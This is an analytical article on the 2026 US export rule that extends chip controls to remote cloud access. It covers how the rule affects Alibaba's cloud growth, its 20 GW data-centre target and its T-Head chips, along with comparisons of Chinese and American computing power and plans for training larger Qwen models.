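The US government argues that limiting chip shipments achieves little if the same companies can use the chips over a network. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule brings remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The bureau's larger concern is that China could use the resulting models to develop better weapons, carry out cyberattacks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation.

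Members of Congress had already made the same argument. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, said that the gap let China "access our tech through the cloud", and the House passed his bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a bureau rule that the bureau had not written itself.

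The argument about consistency is strong, because it is hard to see why Alibaba should be free to rent thousands of chips next door to its building in Malaysia if it may not buy one of the same chips for the building itself. But the controls as a whole may still not work even if they are consistent, and Lau expects them to speed up China's chip industry. American companies and their partners also lose some business because of the rule. AIAIAI.FYI reported that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule.

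Beijing has called the rule "economic coercion". Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The charge is strongest where the rule applies to companies outside China and the US. A Malaysian operator with a Chinese customer must now ask the US government for permission to continue, and the bureau has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

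### Alibaba's warning

On the earnings call of 19 November, Wu said that the new controls would affect Alibaba's products and services in 2027 and that supplies were uncertain. Caixin reported that the 20 GW target might need to be lowered and that the capital expenditure plan would also be somewhat affected. Wu expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in 2027 and by 50% or more in 2028, as Chinese chips became more plentiful.

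If the cloud division's revenue grew for another year at the September quarter's rate of 53%, it would rise from an annual rate of about RMB 244 billion to RMB 373 billion. With growth of 30% to 45%, it would reach RMB 317 billion to 354 billion, so the slowdown would reduce Alibaba's annual revenue by RMB 19 billion to 56 billion.

The remote-access rule may not account for all of that. Nvidia also said it was "no longer shipping" the H200, a powerful but not leading chip, even though the US government had approved some sales to China. Alibaba's forecast does not separate the two effects. Tencent said it saw no impact on its cloud business, because that business mainly runs inference, which it can do on Chinese chips.

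The rule on renting chips threatens Alibaba's 20 GW construction target, perhaps because Alibaba plans to build the data centres with partners. Until November, a foreign partner could have bought American chips and rented them to Alibaba. It now needs a licence to do so on a large scale. A data centre without enough chips earns little, so Alibaba has less reason to build one.

A lower target would also reduce a bill that Alibaba might struggle to pay in the early 2030s, so the rule may not be its only motive. But Alibaba would give up future sales. Citigroup estimated that the full 20 GW could support about $160 billion in outside cloud revenue by fiscal 2033, according to Ma. At that ratio, Alibaba would lose about $8 billion in annual revenue for each gigawatt it drops.

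Wu did not say capital expenditure would fall, and his forecast of a peak in 2027–28 suggests it will rise first. Alibaba plans to spend heavily on producing more T-Head chips, so the rule may change what it buys more than how much it spends. Alibaba was still assessing the rule's effects in November and does not appear to have set a new target by early December.

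## Chips for training frontier models

Alibaba has enough money to equip a cluster for training a frontier model. The research group Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300, one of its leading chips, at roughly $40,000, so 100,000 of them would cost about $4 billion, not counting servers, networks and buildings. Alibaba's capital expenditure in the September quarter of 2026 was $7.5 billion. But Nvidia needs a US licence to sell Alibaba such chips, and Chinese factories cannot yet make comparable ones.

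### From money to computing power

The computation used in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed reached in practice, and the length of the run. A company's budget and power capacity limit how many chips it can use, and that limit depends on which chips it can get.

Epoch AI compares the B300 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which it assumes costs $20,000. The B300 performs about 3.4 times as many operations per second for each dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from memory, often limits the speed of inference, when a trained model generates answers, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training). Training depends more on operations per second, so Chinese chips are a worse value for training than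 for inference.

Gigawatts can be an even more misleading measure of computing capacity. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation, Blackwell. If so, 20 GW of Blackwell chips would do only as much work as about 3.7 GW of Rubin chips.

Analysts therefore often count chips in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, equal to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. At that ratio, Alibaba's estimated 5 to 6 GW would hold 4.5 to 5.4 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* implies that all of China had only about 2 million at the end of 2025. China has added chips since then, but much of Alibaba's capacity must still consist of ordinary servers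 and less efficient AI chips.

Chips in a large training run also fall short of their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from each other. Faster links and better software shorten the wait, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's less mature software to widen its gap with Nvidia in practice. *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (Ye, 2026) reports that Wang Zhaoyang, who runs Alibaba's data centres, said in August that almost none of the company's chips were idle. That shows strong demand, but a chip assigned to a job may still spend much of its time waiting for data.

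Customers and researchers compete for the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Alibaba hasn't published its own split. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead, who has since left, said that meeting delivery demands consumed most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote a massive amount of computing to the next generation of models. Wu now plans to reserve T-Head's best chips for developing models and for close partners, and to buy more chips from other makers for inference, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026).

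### What Nvidia could sell to China

About one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Most were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with export controls, and Alibaba was among the companies that ordered them.

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, which halted sales. It said in July that it would grant licences, but Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about security risks in the chip. In September they told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

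In December 2025 President Trump approved exports of the much more powerful H200. By May 2026 ten Chinese buyers had clearance, but Nvidia had not shipped any, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils the Zhenwu M890 as China’s NVIDIA alternative push hardens*. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200, which suggests that it had delivered some since May.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's computing power. The estimate covers all of China and does not show that Alibaba bought any of these chips.

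### T-Head's chips

T-Head began 2026 with the Zhenwu 810E, a chip that Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jan. 30)* (2026) placed between Nvidia's A800 and H20. In May it unveiled the M890, which it said was three times as powerful as the 810E. Peddie's *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative* puts the M890 at 600 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 60% of the H100's speed. That is slightly better than Huawei's Ascend 950, which Epoch AI rates at half an H100.

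The V900, announced in September, is supposed to triple performance again, this time over the M890. If that applies to 16-bit operations, the V900 would be almost twice as fast as an H100. But TMTPost's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”* notes that T-Head has not published the chip's absolute speed, power consumption, manufacturing process or yield. The tripling could therefore refer to something other than 16-bit speed. The V900 also has 216 GB of memory, more than the 192 GB of Nvidia's B200.

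The table separates what Alibaba says is running from what it plans, mostly on the basis of Wu's remarks in November.

| Chip or project | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| M890 in 128-chip "supernodes" | On commercial sale |
| Cluster of 100,000 M890s | Running |
| Training of the next Qwen model on T-Head chips | Under way |
| V900 | Mass production planned for January–March 2027 |
| V900 clusters of up to 500,000 chips | Commercial use planned for April–June 2027 |
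| J900, the V900's successor | Planned for 2028 |
| T-Head's Hong Kong listing | Confidential application filed |

T-Head had shipped 560,000 AI chips by April 2026, according to company figures that Ye cites. TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance* gives this number as a running total for the whole Zhenwu line, though Peddie attributes it to the M890. Most of the chips must be older than the M890, which T-Head unveiled only in May. If all 560,000 ran at the speed of the 810E, about a fifth of an H100's, they would be equal to about 110,000 H100s. Even if all of them were M890s, they would be equal to 340,000 H100s, a fifth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

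Alibaba's public cloud had just over 100,000 of these chips in May, according to SMM's *T-Head's Self-Developed AI Chips Gain Traction in Auto Industry* (2026). Alibaba has not said how many of the others it uses itself and how many it has sold. Goldman Sachs estimates that T-Head supplies about 10% of Alibaba Cloud's computing power and puts the medium-term goal at 50%, TMTPost reported.

A 500,000-chip cluster would equal about 900,000 H100s, around 15 times the M890 cluster now running, and would take almost as many chips as T-Head had shipped in total by April. The Paper's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026) reports that a cluster can expand to that size, but Alibaba has not said that it will build one that large.

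In May T-Head planned to launch the V900 in the third quarter of 2027, but it has since brought the chip forward by about half a year. TechNode reported that in August Wu expected the company's next chip to reach tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in the second half of 2026. If he meant the V900, T-Head has little time to correct any faults in the first chips before mass production.

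The planned listing could help T-Head pay suppliers in advance, and its prospectus may name them. Alibaba's finance chief said in November that T-Head had applied confidentially to list, according to ifeng's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026). The listing may not happen. Alibaba earlier dropped plans to list its logistics, supermarket and cloud businesses separately (Wang, 2026, *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*).

### Who makes the chips and their memory?

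T-Head depends on outside factories, called foundries, to make its chips, and does not appear to have named the one it uses. The Next Web reports that Chinese foundries can make the M890 without restricted American equipment. TrendForce reports that an earlier T-Head chip used a Chinese 7-nanometre process. The most likely manufacturer is SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC also supplies Huawei, so T-Head would be competing with Huawei for its capacity.

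Specialists disagree about what SMIC's newest process can do. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found the process in a Huawei phone processor, but in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) it judged the process unsuitable for large AI chips because too many would have defects. Epoch AI believes that Huawei already uses the process for the Ascend 950 and has made each piece of silicon smaller so that fewer are lost to defects. T-Head could do the same, but each V900 would then need more pieces of silicon to triple the M890's speed, which would take up more of SMIC's capacity.

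Memory may be the tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Epoch AI considers HBM the main bottleneck for Huawei. The M890 uses HBM3, which the Chinese memory maker CXMT does not plan to mass-produce until 2027, according to China Electronics News. At least some of the M890's memory is therefore probably foreign.

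If the V900 also uses HBM, a full cluster of 500,000 chips would need 108 million gigabytes of it. Epoch AI expects Chinese manufacturers to make enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 Huawei chips with 96 GB each, or 23 million gigabytes. The cluster would need almost five times that amount. Chinese output should grow quickly in 2027 and 2028, but Huawei will want much of it.

### Rivals in China and America

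Tencent has overtaken Alibaba in capital expenditure. It spent RMB 81.4 billion in the September quarter of 2026, according to its own results, compared with Alibaba's RMB 50.5 billion. Wang gives Tencent's spending as RMB 65.1 billion, but that figure is its profit for the quarter. Over the first nine months of 2026, Tencent spent RMB 166 billion and Alibaba about RMB 145 billion.

Tencent's capital expenditure was unusually high in the last two quarters because it prepaid suppliers, its strategy chief, James Mitchell, said in Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Some of the chips it has paid for may therefore arrive much later. A year earlier, when chip supply was limiting its growth in mainland China, Tencent spent only RMB 13.0 billion in the quarter. During a shortage, capital expenditure depends partly on when suppliers will take orders, so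 it is a poor guide to which company has the most computing power.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is private and publishes no comparable accounts. It has relied heavily on renting chips abroad. SemiAnalysis describes it as the largest customer of the American cloud company Oracle, with a shared cluster in Southeast Asia that might reach the equivalent of 250,000 B300s. ByteDance may therefore have more to lose than Alibaba from the US rule on remote access.

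The American companies spend much more. AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and Alibaba spends about 3% of that at its September-quarter rate. The difference looks smaller in gigawatts. TMTPost cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft plans to have 38 GW by 2032, just under twice Alibaba's target for the same year. Amazon's cloud division has reported adding 3.8 GW in one year, while Alibaba would need to add about 2.4 GW a year to reach its target.

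The difference in computing power is wider, because the American companies can install better chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice China's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. These figures leave out T-Head's chips, but including them would add less than 2% to the world total.

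### Setback, delay or spur?

James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, expects the US limits to hurt Chinese AI companies. He told Chan that they still depend heavily on Nvidia's best chips and that the rule on remote access cuts off a large part of their supply. Martin Lau's warning that Tencent's next model will take longer to train supports his view, as do Epoch AI's production estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, and that Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese memory alone.

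The Japanese bank Mizuho expects the rule to cause only a delay, slowing Alibaba's cloud growth in fiscal 2028. It left its investment case unchanged and slightly raised its target price for the shares, partly because scarce computing power could support cloud prices and profit margins, ifeng reported. Mizuho's judgement about the shares could be right even if Qwen falls behind, because Alibaba can earn good money by running modest models for customers on Chinese chips, as Tencent already does.

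Lau and Wu also expect the controls to strengthen Chinese suppliers. Lau thinks all Chinese companies will have to rely on domestic chips in the long run, and Wu said Alibaba's progress with them was "already ahead of our original expectations". Wu expects T-Head to provide the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027, but has an interest in sounding confident while T-Head prepares to sell shares. Guaranteed buyers make it safer for Chinese manufacturers to build factories, and software improves as more engineers use it. But Chinese chips were already in short supply before the rule, so a lack of customers was not holding back production. More orders will not quickly get SMIC better machines or increase CXMT's memory output.

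Lau's two forecasts are compatible, because a shortage can slow training in 2027 and still lead to more Chinese chips by 2030. Even then, the gap with America could widen. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, although Huawei is improving them quickly.

### Training the next Qwen

Wang says Chinese AI companies usually train models on foreign chips and run the finished models on domestic ones. Alibaba has begun to depart from this practice. Wu said in November that Qwen was already training its next model on T-Head chips, according to a Chinese transcript of his remarks.

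Reports of the same call differ on how ready the chips are. Ganglani quotes Wu as saying that the current ones "are already capable of fully supporting" the training of very large models. Yicai Global reported that he expects full support by the first quarter of 2027, when V900 production is due to start. According to TMTPost, Alibaba also says its M890 cluster has handled both training and inference for models with more than 2 trillion parameters. So it is credible that T-Head chips can train a large model, but Alibaba has not said how long a full training run takes or how many chips it needs.

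Wu suggested that chip supply is holding Qwen back. He said Alibaba will be "in a better position to control and pace" the development of its models once T-Head's production increases in 2027 or 2028.

Alibaba's next models will need much more computation to train. Qwen4 Max, released in November, has 2.4 trillion parameters, and Wu plans models with 5 to 10 trillion. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data. With the same data, the larger models would need about two to four times as much computation as Qwen4 Max, or 4 to 17 times as much if the data grew in proportion to the parameters. These figures are rough because many large models use only some of their parameters at each step, and Alibaba could change that share.

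A full V900 cluster would have 15 times the computing power of the present M890 cluster and could cover most of that range. A fifth as many V900s would provide three times the present computing power, enough for the lower end if Alibaba also allowed more time. The plan for 10 trillion parameters therefore depends heavily on how many V900s the factories deliver in 2027, and Alibaba has not published a number.

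By its own assessment, Alibaba ranks Qwen4 Max among the world's leading models for coding and AI agent work. Tencent's Hy4 was first among Chinese models on the Agent Arena leaderboard on 6 November, before Qwen4 Max came out. Neither ranking measures how far Qwen is behind the best American models. Qwen4 Max came out in the same week as the US rule, so its quality reflects the chips that Alibaba could use before then. The model that Alibaba is now training on T-Head chips will be a better test of what it can do without Nvidia's.
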